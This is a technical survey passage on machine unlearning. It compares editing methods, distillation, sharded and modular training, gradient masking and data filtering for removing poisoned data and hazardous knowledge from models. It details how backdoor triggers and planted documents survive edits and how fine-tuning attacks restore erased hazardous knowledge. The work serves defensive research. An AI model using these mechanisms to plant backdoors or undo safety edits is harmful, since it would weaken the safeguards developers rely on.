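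Other findings by Clarke and colleagues don't fit any product of likelihood factors. Replacing the AdamW optimiser with plain gradient descent prevented one model from learning to answer in German. Adding clean data weakened the backdoor again once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. Bayes' rule includes neither the optimiser nor the grouping of data into batches. The regression also doesn't explain why 50,000 or more poisoned lists taught a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, the backdoor without any clean data.

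### The defence of local approximations

Critics of influence functions had found almost no correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing one training example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution of trained models so little that differences between random seeds hide the effect. When they averaged over many seeds, the predicted and actual effects correlated strongly.

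Daheim and colleagues' analysis also supports subtracting weights when fine-tuning has moved them only a little and the loss is nearly flat between the models. The error comes from differences in slope between the models, so it should be small in that case. Someone who can measure the unwanted behaviour can also tune the scale of the edit, as Ilharco and colleagues did, whether or not a posterior justifies it.

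These replies are convincing for small deletions. If the erased data supply 1% of the precision in every direction, one Newton step on a Gaussian posterior removes 99% of their effect on the weights. With a unique trigger, the same step removes only about 1% of the effect. Averaging over seeds doesn't reduce this error, because it comes from the size of the deletion and is the same in every run. A developer also can't tune an edit against a backdoor whose trigger nobody has found.

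## Whether edited language models still carry the harmful influence

An edit can succeed by making the model match one retrained without the erased data, which is the target of division, or by removing the harmful behaviour or knowledge, which is usually what the developer wants. An edit that does one mostly does the other when the erased data is poison, but often doesn't when it is dangerous knowledge.

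### Two standards of success

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that only the first standard should be called "machine unlearning". Their definition requires the distribution of edited models to lie within a set distance of the distribution of models retrained on the retained data. The distance can be measured in parameters or behaviour, but the reference is always the retrained model. The second standard has no such reference, so someone has to decide what the model must not do. A ban on helping with bombs, for instance, might cover only step-by-step instructions, or it might also cover a lot of ordinary chemistry.

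*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) makes a similar distinction but uses "unlearning" for the other of the two goals. It defines untraining as removing the influence of the listed examples, and an untrained model may still predict those examples correctly. Unlearning treats the listed examples as a sample of some concept, and it succeeds when the model predicts them no better than a model that never saw any instance of the concept.

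Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of hazardous questions correctly, a retrained model would answer 50%, and guessing gives 25%. On this test, an edit that lowers the score to 50% meets the first standard, matching the retrained model, but not the second, scoring no better than guessing. An edit that lowers the score to 25% meets only the second.

Yoon and colleagues show that the common benchmarks mix up matching a model retrained without the data and failing to give the answers. TOFU, a set of questions about invented people, originally compared the edited model's probabilities with those of a retrained model. Several later teams kept the questions but dropped the retrained model, and counted any failure to reproduce the answers as success. WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, has no retrained model to compare with, so a lower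 score counts as better. A model that refuses every question can do very well on tests like these, although a retrained model would still get some answers partly right.

### Dangerous knowledge in harmless data

Retraining can leave a dangerous fact in place because the retained data imply it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, give the example of toxic molecules, whose formulas a reader can derive from high-school chemistry even after the documents that state them are deleted. They also describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because its training set includes people's own photographs of the character.

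Exact division would also leave such knowledge in the model. Suppose a hazardous quantity is the sum of two harmless ones, and the retained data give independent estimates of the two, each with a variance of 0.05. The sum then has a variance of 0.1, or a precision of 10. A dangerous document that states the sum adds 90 more. Dividing the document out removes 90% of the precision but only widens the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.32. If the true sum is 20, the cleaned model still gives it to within about 2%.

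The quotient is correct here, so the problem doesn't come from any of the faults of division. Erasing more data would help, but Bogen and colleagues doubt that anyone can say where to stop, since erasing all of high-school chemistry would remove far more than the hazardous information. Even after more data is erased, a user could supply the missing information in the prompt.

A developer can also meet the standard for behaviour but not the one for data removal, by suppressing a behaviour without removing its source. In the five-observation example, adding a sixth observation at −9.4 would bring the mean from 2.5 back to the correct 0.8, but the precision would be 7 instead of 5, and the poison would still be in the posterior. Bogen and colleagues think that this kind of suppression is often what people want and that it can be enough, but it would not satisfy a law that required the removal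 of the data. If someone's complaint is that they never consented to the use of their records, removing the records may be enough, even if the model can still infer things about them from other people's data.

Poisoned data provides a clearer test of an edit. If the erased set contains every poisoned example, a model retrained without that set has no backdoor, so the edited model should have none by either standard.

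### Poison that survives the edits

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, ran this test under conditions that favoured the editing methods, giving each one the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the compute used for the original training. They tested ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. In the main tests, they poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training set.

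There were four kinds of poison. Indiscriminate poison lowers accuracy on everything. Targeted poison makes the classifier mislabel one chosen picture. Backdoor poison makes the language model misjudge any review containing the trigger word "Disney". Gaussian poison is random noise that does no harm but leaves a measurable trace in the model.

The eight methods cover most of the usual approaches. Three continue training on the retained data, one plainly, one with added noise, and one in the last few layers only. A fourth retrains the last layers from scratch. The other four are gradient ascent; SCRUB and NegGrad+, which push the model away from the erased data while training it on the rest; and selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which shrinks the weights that matter most to the erased data.

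No method removed every kind of poison, and success varied a great deal. These are the image classifier's results after ten further passes through the data, with 1,250 images carrying indiscriminate poison:

| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Poisoned, before any edit | 69.6% |
| Continued training on the retained data | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 84.2% |
| Continued training, last layers only | 63.8% |
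| Last layers retrained from scratch | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 10.0% |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.2% |

Continued training repaired most of the damage, while gradient ascent reduced the classifier to guessing among ten classes. (Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB completely fails against this attack, but their own figures show a recovery of more than 14 points.)

Continued training did much worse against targeted poison, and no method removed the targeted poison or the backdoor. Gradient ascent weakened the targeted poison in the image classifier, but it also lowered test accuracy by well over 10 points. It brought no similar improvement in GPT-2.

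The Gaussian poison allows a finer measurement. Pawelczyk and colleagues stored the noise they added to each image, then scored how closely it aligned with the gradient of the model's loss at the clean version of that image. For a model that was not trained on the noise, the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In one test, the mean score had a magnitude of 0.35 before the edit and 0.23 after continued training with added noise, so the edit removed about a third of the trace. An ordinary membership attack did not detect such failures, so most of the methods looked successful on that test.

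### Why the poison stays

Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two explanations and support them with experiments on linear and logistic regression. The first is that poison moves the model much further than the same number of clean examples would, so undoing it takes more steps than the budget allows. The second is that poison moves the weights at right angles to the directions clean data can move them. Training on clean data then does little to reverse the change, and removing it completely requires gradients from the poisoned examples.

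The second explanation closely resembles a large removed share, though Pawelczyk and colleagues don't put it that way. In the linear model with a trigger phrase, no clean example contains the trigger, so only the prior pulls the trigger's weight towards zero. Suppose an ordinary word has a precision of 10,000. Gradient descent then needs a step size of about 1/10,000 to stay stable, and each step on the retained data shrinks the trigger's weight by only 0.01%. Halving the weight takes about 6,900 steps. If indiscriminate poison mainly disturbs directions that the clean data also determine, it would be easier to correct, which would explain why continued training worked so well against it.

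Gradient ascent uses the poisoned examples, so its failure needs another explanation. The most likely one, given in the previous section, is that it ignores the curvature and has no stopping point. If so, one group of methods fails because it leaves out the erased data's likelihood factor, while gradient ascent includes that factor but does nothing to keep the other weights from changing.

The targeted attack fooled the classifier on only about 30% of the chosen pictures, so the others could not be used to test removal. Some methods improved with extra steps, so the 10% compute budget explains part of the failure. But a method that needs much more compute than that loses most of its advantage over retraining.

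### Removal with an incomplete list

*MUBox* (2025) also found mixed results in later tests on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. The editing methods again received the full list of poisoned examples, but their effectiveness varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack. When 2,500 or 5,000 images had flipped labels, a method that pushes many weights to zero best balanced removing the poison with preserving accuracy. Another method preserved test accuracy when removing 2,500 images but not 5,000.

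The most encouraging results come from a harder problem, in which the developer has found only some of the poisoned data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that SSD removed a well-known backdoor, BadNet, when the researchers knew only 10% of its examples. Retraining failed to remove the effects of manipulating 1% of the training data even when the researchers knew 80% of the manipulated examples, because the other 20% were enough to bring the effects back.

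The linear trigger model suggests how an edit could do much better than retraining. SSD compares each weight's average effect on the loss over the known poison with its average effect over the whole dataset, then shrinks the weights for which the ratio is high. Because both quantities are averages, the ratio hardly depends on how many poisoned examples the developer has found. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 examples contain the trigger and the developer knows ten of them. Each known example adds an average of 1 unit of precision to the trigger's weight, while each example in the whole dataset adds an average of 0.01. The ratio is therefore 100, and if SSD divides the weight by it, the weight falls from 0.99 to 0.01. Dividing the ten known examples out of the posterior exactly would leave the weight at 90/91, or 0.989.

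SSD succeeds here because it sets the trigger's weight near zero instead of following Bayes' rule. The weight would also be near zero without the harmful data, because the trigger phrase occurs nowhere else. If clean documents also used the phrase, SSD would shrink their contribution to the weight too.

In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) developed a version of SSD that is less affected by outliers. It removed more of the poison and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. However, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that the original SSD failed against their attacks, even with the complete list and a range of settings. They attribute the difference to their more adversarial poison. One guess is that a visible trigger may depend on a few identifiable weights, while slight changes spread over an image may not.

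### Training towards predicted outputs

*Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) attributes many failures of editing to unknown targets. Gradient ascent should stop when the loss on an erased example reaches the value it would have in a retrained model. Nobody knows that value, and it differs between examples, so a single run goes too far on some and not far enough on others.

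Their method, datamodel matching, first predicts what a retrained model would output and then trains the existing model to give those outputs. The predictions come from a datamodel, a simple formula for how one output depends on the training set. One way to build it is to train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a linear regression, which gives each training example i a coefficient βᵢ for that output. The predicted output after a deletion is then

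output of the full model − Σ βᵢ over the erased examples.

If the output is a log-odds, this subtraction divides the odds. Suppose a poisoned classifier gives a wrong label with probability 0.9, a log-odds of 2.2, and the poison's coefficients add up to 4.4. Subtracting them gives a predicted log-odds of −2.2, or a probability of 0.1. Datamodels are therefore one way to estimate the unknown divisor that *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* needs for each answer.

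The second stage trains on a sample of the whole dataset that includes the erased examples, each with its predicted output as the target. This corrects the weakness of continued training on clean data. In the trigger example above, a hundred erased examples with targets near zero would reduce the trigger's weight by about 1% per step instead of 0.01%, halving it in about 70 steps instead of 6,900.

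Georgiev and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers. For each picture, they used KL divergence to compare the distribution of edited models' outputs with that of retrained models' outputs. They reported the 95th percentile separately for erased, retained and new pictures, because an average can hide bad cases. Datamodel matching did better than earlier methods at every level of compute they compared, and it approached the quality of full retraining with much less compute. Training towards the datamodels' predictions worked nearly as well as training towards the outputs of models that had never seen the erased data.

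This edit comes closer than the others to meeting the first standard on a neural network, but the linear formula could fail on a backdoor. In one set of experiments described earlier, 100 planted documents had no effect while 250 always worked. If an attacker plants 250 documents and each random subset contains half the data, nearly every subset will hold between 110 and 140 of them. The regression would then have to predict how a model trained on none of the planted documents would behave, using only models trained on more than a hundred. Georgiev and colleagues' tests don't show whether it can. If it can't, the error would be in the estimated divisor, and a better datamodel could correct it.

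### How much dangerous knowledge returns

Researchers also test whether an edited language model can relearn what the edit removed, because anyone who can fine-tune the model can try to restore it. In a relearning test, they briefly train the model on related material and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns.

In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied twelve editing methods to the language model Llama-3.1-8B to remove the hazardous biology and computer-security knowledge that WMDP measures. They then gave eleven of the edited models the same modest amount of further training.

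| Edit | Relative fall in accuracy on hazardous questions | Percentage points regained |
|---|---|---|
| Three edits that barely changed the model | under 1% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| RMU | 48.4% | 27.4 |
| Adaptive RMU | 53.9% | 30.2 |
| Three preference-based edits | 9% to 32% | at least 5.9 |
| Gradient ascent and two other destructive edits | 55% to 59% | 0 to 1.2 |

RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, pushes the model's internal activity in a random direction whenever it processes hazardous text. Ataee and Triantafillou report that gradient ascent lowered accuracy to chance, which is 25% on questions with four options. This was a relative fall of 55.1%, so the original accuracy must have been about 56%. From that starting point, RMU lowered accuracy by about 27 points and adaptive RMU by about 30, which means relearning restored essentially all of the lost accuracy.

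Only the destructive edits seem to resist relearning, and they do so because they break the model. After gradient ascent, perplexity on ordinary encyclopedia text was about a thousand times the original. A small recovery during relearning is therefore meaningful only if the edited model still performs well on other tasks. The edits that preserved general ability often damaged related subjects. For example, adaptive RMU lowered accuracy on ordinary virology, college biology and computer security by 49.2%, almost as much as on the hazardous questions.

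The points regained can also mislead when edits start from different accuracies, because a weak edit leaves little to regain. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares models with nearly identical accuracy before relearning, and measures how many held-out questions each answers correctly afterwards. Adding the paper's own method to an existing edit consistently lowered this final accuracy on both datasets tested, so such edits can reduce the problem even if they don't eliminate it.

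Two known faults of division are consistent with these results, though Ataee and Triantafillou don't relate the results to Bayes' rule. Gradient ascent again ignores curvature. The other edits leave likelihood factors in place, because developers represent hazardous knowledge with a small curated collection of text, while the model also learned that knowledge from many other documents. RMU differs from division more fundamentally, because it adds a disturbance and divides out nothing. Further training can undo the disturbance while leaving what the model originally learned in place.

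### Identical outputs from different weights

These edits may have been poor, and a model that perfectly matched a retrained one may resist relearning. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained a second model of the same design on the English alone, to serve as the ideal result of removing Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the divergence between the two was close to zero.

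Over 500 steps of training on Korean, the edited model learned the language much faster than the model that had never seen any. The same happened at every learning rate tested, and with models that had learned multiplication and division alongside addition and subtraction. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned about as slowly as the one that had never seen the data.

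An edited network can give the same outputs as one that never learned the forbidden task, yet start relearning the task much faster. This couldn't happen in a linear model with enough varied data, because equal outputs would mean equal weights. It can happen in a network with two weights in series. Suppose the network's output on the forbidden task is a × b, and training has set both weights to 1. An edit sets b to 0, so the output is 0. A network that never learned the task also has b at 0 and outputs 0, but its a is still at a small starting value, say 0.01. If both networks are then trained towards an output of 1, minimising half the squared error with step size η, the first step changes b by ηa and the output by ηa². The output changes by η in the edited network and 0.0001η in the other, so the edited network's first step is ten thousand times as large.

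This problem comes from matching outputs, not from the faults of division. Matching outputs doesn't require a to change, whereas dividing the erased data out of an exact posterior would also remove their effect on a. Nguyen and colleagues proved that a cleaned posterior close to the retained one must give similar predictions, but similar predictions don't imply that the posteriors are close. This also limits datamodel matching. Predicting the retrained model's outputs more accurately can't by itself prevent fast relearning, because Lee and colleagues used the true outputs and still saw it.

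### Distillation into a fresh network

The randomly initialised copy suggests a remedy, which is to distil the edited model into a new model with random weights. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues applied an ordinary edit to the teacher, then distilled it into such a student. The student learned the behaviour that the teacher still showed, but did not copy the weights in which the suppressed skill survived.

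Researchers distilled models that had been edited in one of three ways: gradient ascent on the erased data combined with ordinary training on the rest, training for maximum uncertainty on the erased data, and RMU. With all three, the distilled model relearned the erased material much more slowly than its edited teacher, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic test, distillation worked less well with RMU, which left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to remove, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the uncertainty method.

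Training a student from scratch takes a great deal of compute, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the edited model's weights and then repairs the damaged copy by distillation:

starting weights of the student = (1 − α) × edited weights + αβ × random noise.

The constant α sets how much of the old network to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. In the two-weight example, an α of 0.6 shrinks a from 1 to 0.4 if we ignore the noise. The first relearning step then changes the output by 0.16η instead of η, if the repair doesn't restore a. A larger α gives more protection against relearning but leaves more to repair.

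At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the compute. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. This may matter more than the saving in compute, because labelling a whole pretraining set is often impossible. Lee and colleagues report that UNDO also made edits more resistant on WMDP, but the comparison with full retraining comes from the small language and arithmetic models.

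Distillation moves the model towards the edited teacher instead of the retained posterior. If the teacher wrongly refuses ordinary chemistry questions, the student will learn to refuse them too. Whether a backdoor survives should depend on the text used for distillation. A fresh student that never reads the trigger has no example of the teacher's response to copy. But if the text still contains the poisoned documents and the edit hasn't changed the teacher's response to the trigger, the student would learn that response. Lee and colleagues tested the removal of skills rather than backdoors, so the claim about backdoors remains a prediction.

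## Training so that harmful data can be left out or removed later

An edit to a finished model must separate the contributions of different training data after training has mixed them. A developer who expects to remove data later can keep these contributions separate from the start, or leave suspect data out. Five designs do this, and they differ most in how much the developer must know about the harm before training begins. Another method tries to separate harmful knowledge after pretraining.

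### One model for each part of the data

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) splits the training set at random into parts, called shards, and trains a separate model on each. The models never exchange updates, and they vote on each prediction. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The removal is exact for any kind of model, because no other model was trained on the example. Voting also avoids the errors from multiplying fitted subposteriors.

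With N examples in total, one deletion means retraining on N/S − 1 of them. For K deletions handled together, the expected number is

N × [1 − (1 − 1/S)^K] − K.

The term in square brackets is the expected fraction of shards that contain at least one deleted example. With a million examples and 20 shards, one deletion takes 5% of the work of full retraining, 20 deletions take 64%, and 60 take 95%. This matches Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that the benefit of sharding is gone once there are about three times as many deletions as shards.

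Poison scattered through the data is therefore hard to remove without extensive retraining. If 250 poisoned documents fall at random into 20 shards, the chance that any given shard contains none is about 3 in a million, so removing them all means retraining everything. With 1,000 shards, only about 22% of the data would need retraining, but each model would learn from just a thousandth of the data. Even on simple tasks such as reading digits, accuracy fell by more than 5 percentage points in experiments with more than 20 shards.

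Adding each shard's data in slices and storing the weights before each new slice saves some further work. Retraining can then restart from the last weights stored before the deleted example was added. For a single deletion, this saves at most a third of the work on average, because the late stages train on the most data and nearly always have to be repeated.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, deleting 8 shopping records was 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and deleting 18 pictures of house numbers was 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, deleting 39 images was only 1.36 times faster, and the rate at which the model's top five guesses included the correct label fell by 19 percentage points. Starting every shard's model from the same pretrained network makes the accuracy loss much smaller, but any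 harmful data used to train that network then affects all the models.

Bourtoule and colleagues designed the method for privacy and explicitly left poisoning out of scope. The voting may still help against it. If 250 poisoned documents are spread over 20 shards, each model trains on about 12, and in the experiments with gibberish triggers even 100 were too few to work. But an attacker who knew about the shards could plant 20 times as many.

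A developer can also group the data by source instead of at random. A bad source then affects only one of the 20 models, and the other 19 can outvote that model until the developer retrains it.

### Subtracting a contributor's stored site

Sharding requires running every model for every prediction. The alternative is to keep one posterior and store each contributor's site. *Bayesian Variational Federated Learning and Unlearning in Decentralized Networks* (Gong, Simeone and Kang, 2021) does this for federated learning, in which several organisations or devices train a shared model without handing over their data. Each contributor in turn divides its own site out of the shared posterior, refits to its own data, stores the new site and passes on the updated posterior. To delete a contributor, the method subtracts its site's natural parameters from those of the posterior.

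With a conjugate prior, subtracting a site is exact and the other sites need no refitting. In other models, subtraction leaves the remaining sites out of date. Gong and colleagues tested one such model, with a single parameter and ten contributors. Subtracting one site brought the posterior about as close to the true posterior for the retained data as retraining eventually did. They did not test a contributor whose data conflicted with everyone else's.

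For example, suppose two hospitals each count infections for ten days. The daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, and θ, the logarithm of the daily rate, has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and precision 1. The honest hospital reports 10 infections in total, and the one with poisoned data reports 100.

| Variational posterior | Daily rate at the mean of θ | Precision of θ |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to both hospitals | 5.4 | 109 |
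| Poisoned hospital's site subtracted | 2.3 | 55 |
| Honest hospital's site refitted once | 1.3 | 25 |
| Refitted twice | 1.02 | 14 |
| Refitted three times | 0.97 | 11.5 |
| Retrained on the honest hospital alone | 0.96 | 11.0 |

Subtraction alone leaves an estimated infection rate more than twice the correct one, with far too little uncertainty. The honest hospital's site has a precision of 54 instead of about 10 because it was fitted at a high infection rate, where the Poisson likelihood is more sharply curved.

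If the second hospital had reported 12 infections instead of 100, subtraction would have given a mean within a tenth of a standard deviation of the retrained one, and refitting would hardly matter. More refitting is needed when the erased contributor had moved the posterior further, so poisoned data needs the most.

Refitting is possible here because the remaining contributors still hold their own data, but they have to be available and willing to take part.

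Neural networks trained this way usually have no sites to subtract. In *Federated Unlearning* (2022), the departing contributor instead runs gradient ascent on its own data. The ascent would normally be unbounded, so the weights must stay within a fixed distance of a reference model built from the other contributors' models. The other contributors then train for a few more rounds, and the resulting model performs about as well as a retrained one. But the method relies on the departing contributor to do the unlearning, so it is of little use when that contributor is the attacker.

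*Forget-SVGD* (2021) handles posteriors stored as a set of sample points. It minimises the same kind of objective as Nguyen and colleagues' upper bound, so it also relies on the old posterior being accurate.

Other federated methods group contributors into clusters and retrain only the affected cluster. A survey, *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026), notes that these methods need accurate records of whose data went where.

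### Experts trained on separate data

In a mixture-of-experts language model, each layer contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, use this structure to train separate experts on separate datasets. They first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public text. Each data owner then takes a copy, adds one expert per layer, and trains only those experts and their entries in the router. Because every owner's experts are trained alongside the same frozen public model, the owners can combine them without joint training.

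Removing a dataset means deleting its experts and their router entries. The other weights don't need refitting because that data never changed them.

Adding seven datasets, including news, code and Reddit posts, raised the average score over 31 tasks from the public model's 42.4 to 52.4. A smaller version with three added datasets scored 47.8 on its tests. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the same data together scored 46.3 with the same compute and 51.5 with twice as much. Deleting the news experts made the model worse at writing news but barely affected unrelated tasks. The main drawback is that the full version takes more compute to run, since it uses 20 billion parameters for each token instead of 7 billion.

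The score of 52.4 includes an optional step that tunes the router on public text after the experts are combined. Because all the experts are present during that tuning, a deleted dataset may still slightly influence the remaining router entries. Skipping the step avoids this problem but lowers the score to 51.3.

A larger limit is that everything else depends on the public model, so harmful documents in its trillion training tokens are as hard to remove as they would be from any other model.

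### Confining a subject to removable weights

Dangerous knowledge is usually scattered through ordinary text rather than supplied by one owner, so a developer has to separate it by subject. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to do this during training. The method blocks gradients so that chosen data change only chosen weights, which the developer can delete afterwards.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the idea into selective gradient masking, in work from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They reserve a few weights in each layer for the unwanted subject and treat three kinds of text differently:

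- Text labelled as the unwanted subject updates only the reserved weights.
- Text that is confidently labelled as something else passes through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
- Text with no clear label trains the whole network in the ordinary way.

At the end they set the reserved weights to zero.

One test of masking used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. At any given level of general knowledge, the masked model was worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Masking needed about 5% more compute to reach the same general performance. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the lost knowledge, the same as for the strictest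 filter, compared with 13 million after unlearning with RMU.

Masking can work better than filtering out the articles because labels are imperfect. Plenty of biology is in articles labeled as something else, and with filtering, the whole network still trains on it.

Shilov and colleagues measured the difference with a smaller model trained on English and Spanish children's stories. They left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After the reserved weights were removed, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once labelled Spanish had trained the reserved weights, unlabelled Spanish mostly changed those weights too. Leakage into the other weights was also lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

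This effect requires labelled examples of the same kind. An unsuspected backdoor has no labelled examples, so I expect its documents to train the whole network as usual.

 

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give each subject its own removable module. Their main model had 800 million parameters and four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module can be switched on or off separately, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

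One measure of what a model still knows about a removed subject is the share of an ordinary training run needed to reach the same loss. With half the labels missing, this share was 60% for the modules and 85% for filtering. With full labels, the modules closely matched filtering at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

The match does not mean the data was removed exactly, because half of the training batches on the four subjects also updated the shared weights in the 800-million-parameter model. The relearning test was mild, at about half a million tokens. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later instruction training would preserve the separation.

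*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) is the largest test of gradient routing so far, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. It targets unwanted behaviour instead of knowledge, and routes updates into small add-on modules while the pretrained model stays frozen.

### Moving knowledge after pretraining

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REX, a method meant to separate hazardous knowledge from general knowledge in a model that has already been trained, which is what most developers have. REX adds eight experts to each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, copied from the existing experts that are used more for hazardous text than for general text. Further training steers hazardous text to the new experts and general text to the old ones. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light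 round of RMU to the remaining model.

Qwen3.5's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 83.2% to 32.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 82.4% to 77.2%.

In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the experts lowered the biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%. Much of the knowledge was evidently still in the remaining weights, because the round of RMU then lowered the score to 29.6%.

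Jin and colleagues report that the removal lasts. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the Qwen3.5 score rose only to 42.8%, while a model treated with RMU alone went from 44.1% to 78.3%. But the comparison favours REX, because the researchers put the hazardous experts back before the fine-tuning to absorb any relevant updates, then deleted them again. A developer can do that before release, but someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so the comparison provides little evidence of what their fine-tuning would restore.

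### Leaving the data out from the start

The simplest approach is to never train on the harmful data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and filtered text about biological threats out of some of the training sets. The filter flags documents with at least two terms from a blocklist, and a small classifier then selects which of them to drop. A stricter version skips the classifier and drops every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

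A model can score 46% on the original WMDP biology test by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers tested the filtered models on a version where the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their general abilities showed no decline.

The models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as the best defences added after training could withstand. Unlike an edited network, they had no suppressed skill for fine-tuning to revive. O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large number, since anyone able to run a hundred can run thousands. They think good data may be harder for an attacker to get, and point out that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

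Models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and they answered questions about a relevant paper well when given its abstract. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity on harmful text, blocked this. No combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

Filtering also seems to work poorly against general tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not tendencies that a model can learn from almost any part of its training data.

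Filters miss some harmful documents and remove some harmless ones. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the target documents, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) discards less harmless text by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. For its largest models, token filtering multiplied the compute needed to reach a given loss on the removed subject by over 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

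Missed documents matter more when they are poisoned, because a few hundred can sustain a backdoor. A filter for biology data wouldn't be designed to detect them, and some harmful data can pass even a filter designed to catch it.

### What must be known before training

Suppose a developer finds out after training that an attacker planted 250 documents.

| Design | What the developer must know before training | How to remove the 250 documents |
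|---|---|---|
| Sharded training | Nothing about the harm | Retrain every shard that contains one |
| Stored sites | Who contributed which data | Subtract the contributor's site and refit the others |
| Separate experts | Which sources might have to go | Delete the source's experts, if it had its own |
| Gradient masking | The harmful subject, with labelled examples | Retrain, unless the labelled examples resembled the poison |
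| Filtering | The harmful subject, and how to find nearly all of it | Retrain without them |

Sharding, stored sites and separate experts divide the data by where it came from or at random. The developer needs to keep good records but doesn't need to foresee what will go wrong, so these designs suit withdrawn consent and poisoned data from a single source. They are much less useful for removing a dangerous subject. Virology, for example, appears in public web pages, academic papers and forum posts, so if one source is deleted, the model can still learn it from the others.

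Masking and filtering divide the data by subject, so they can deal with virology wherever it appears, but only if someone identified it as dangerous before training. REX lets the developer choose the subject later, but the separation is less complete.

A developer could combine the two approaches by filtering out subjects already known to be dangerous and training separate experts on the sources that seem least trustworthy. This would not protect against an attacker who spreads poisoned documents through the public text that all the experts build on. Neither source records nor labels would identify those documents, so the developer would have to find them and retrain.
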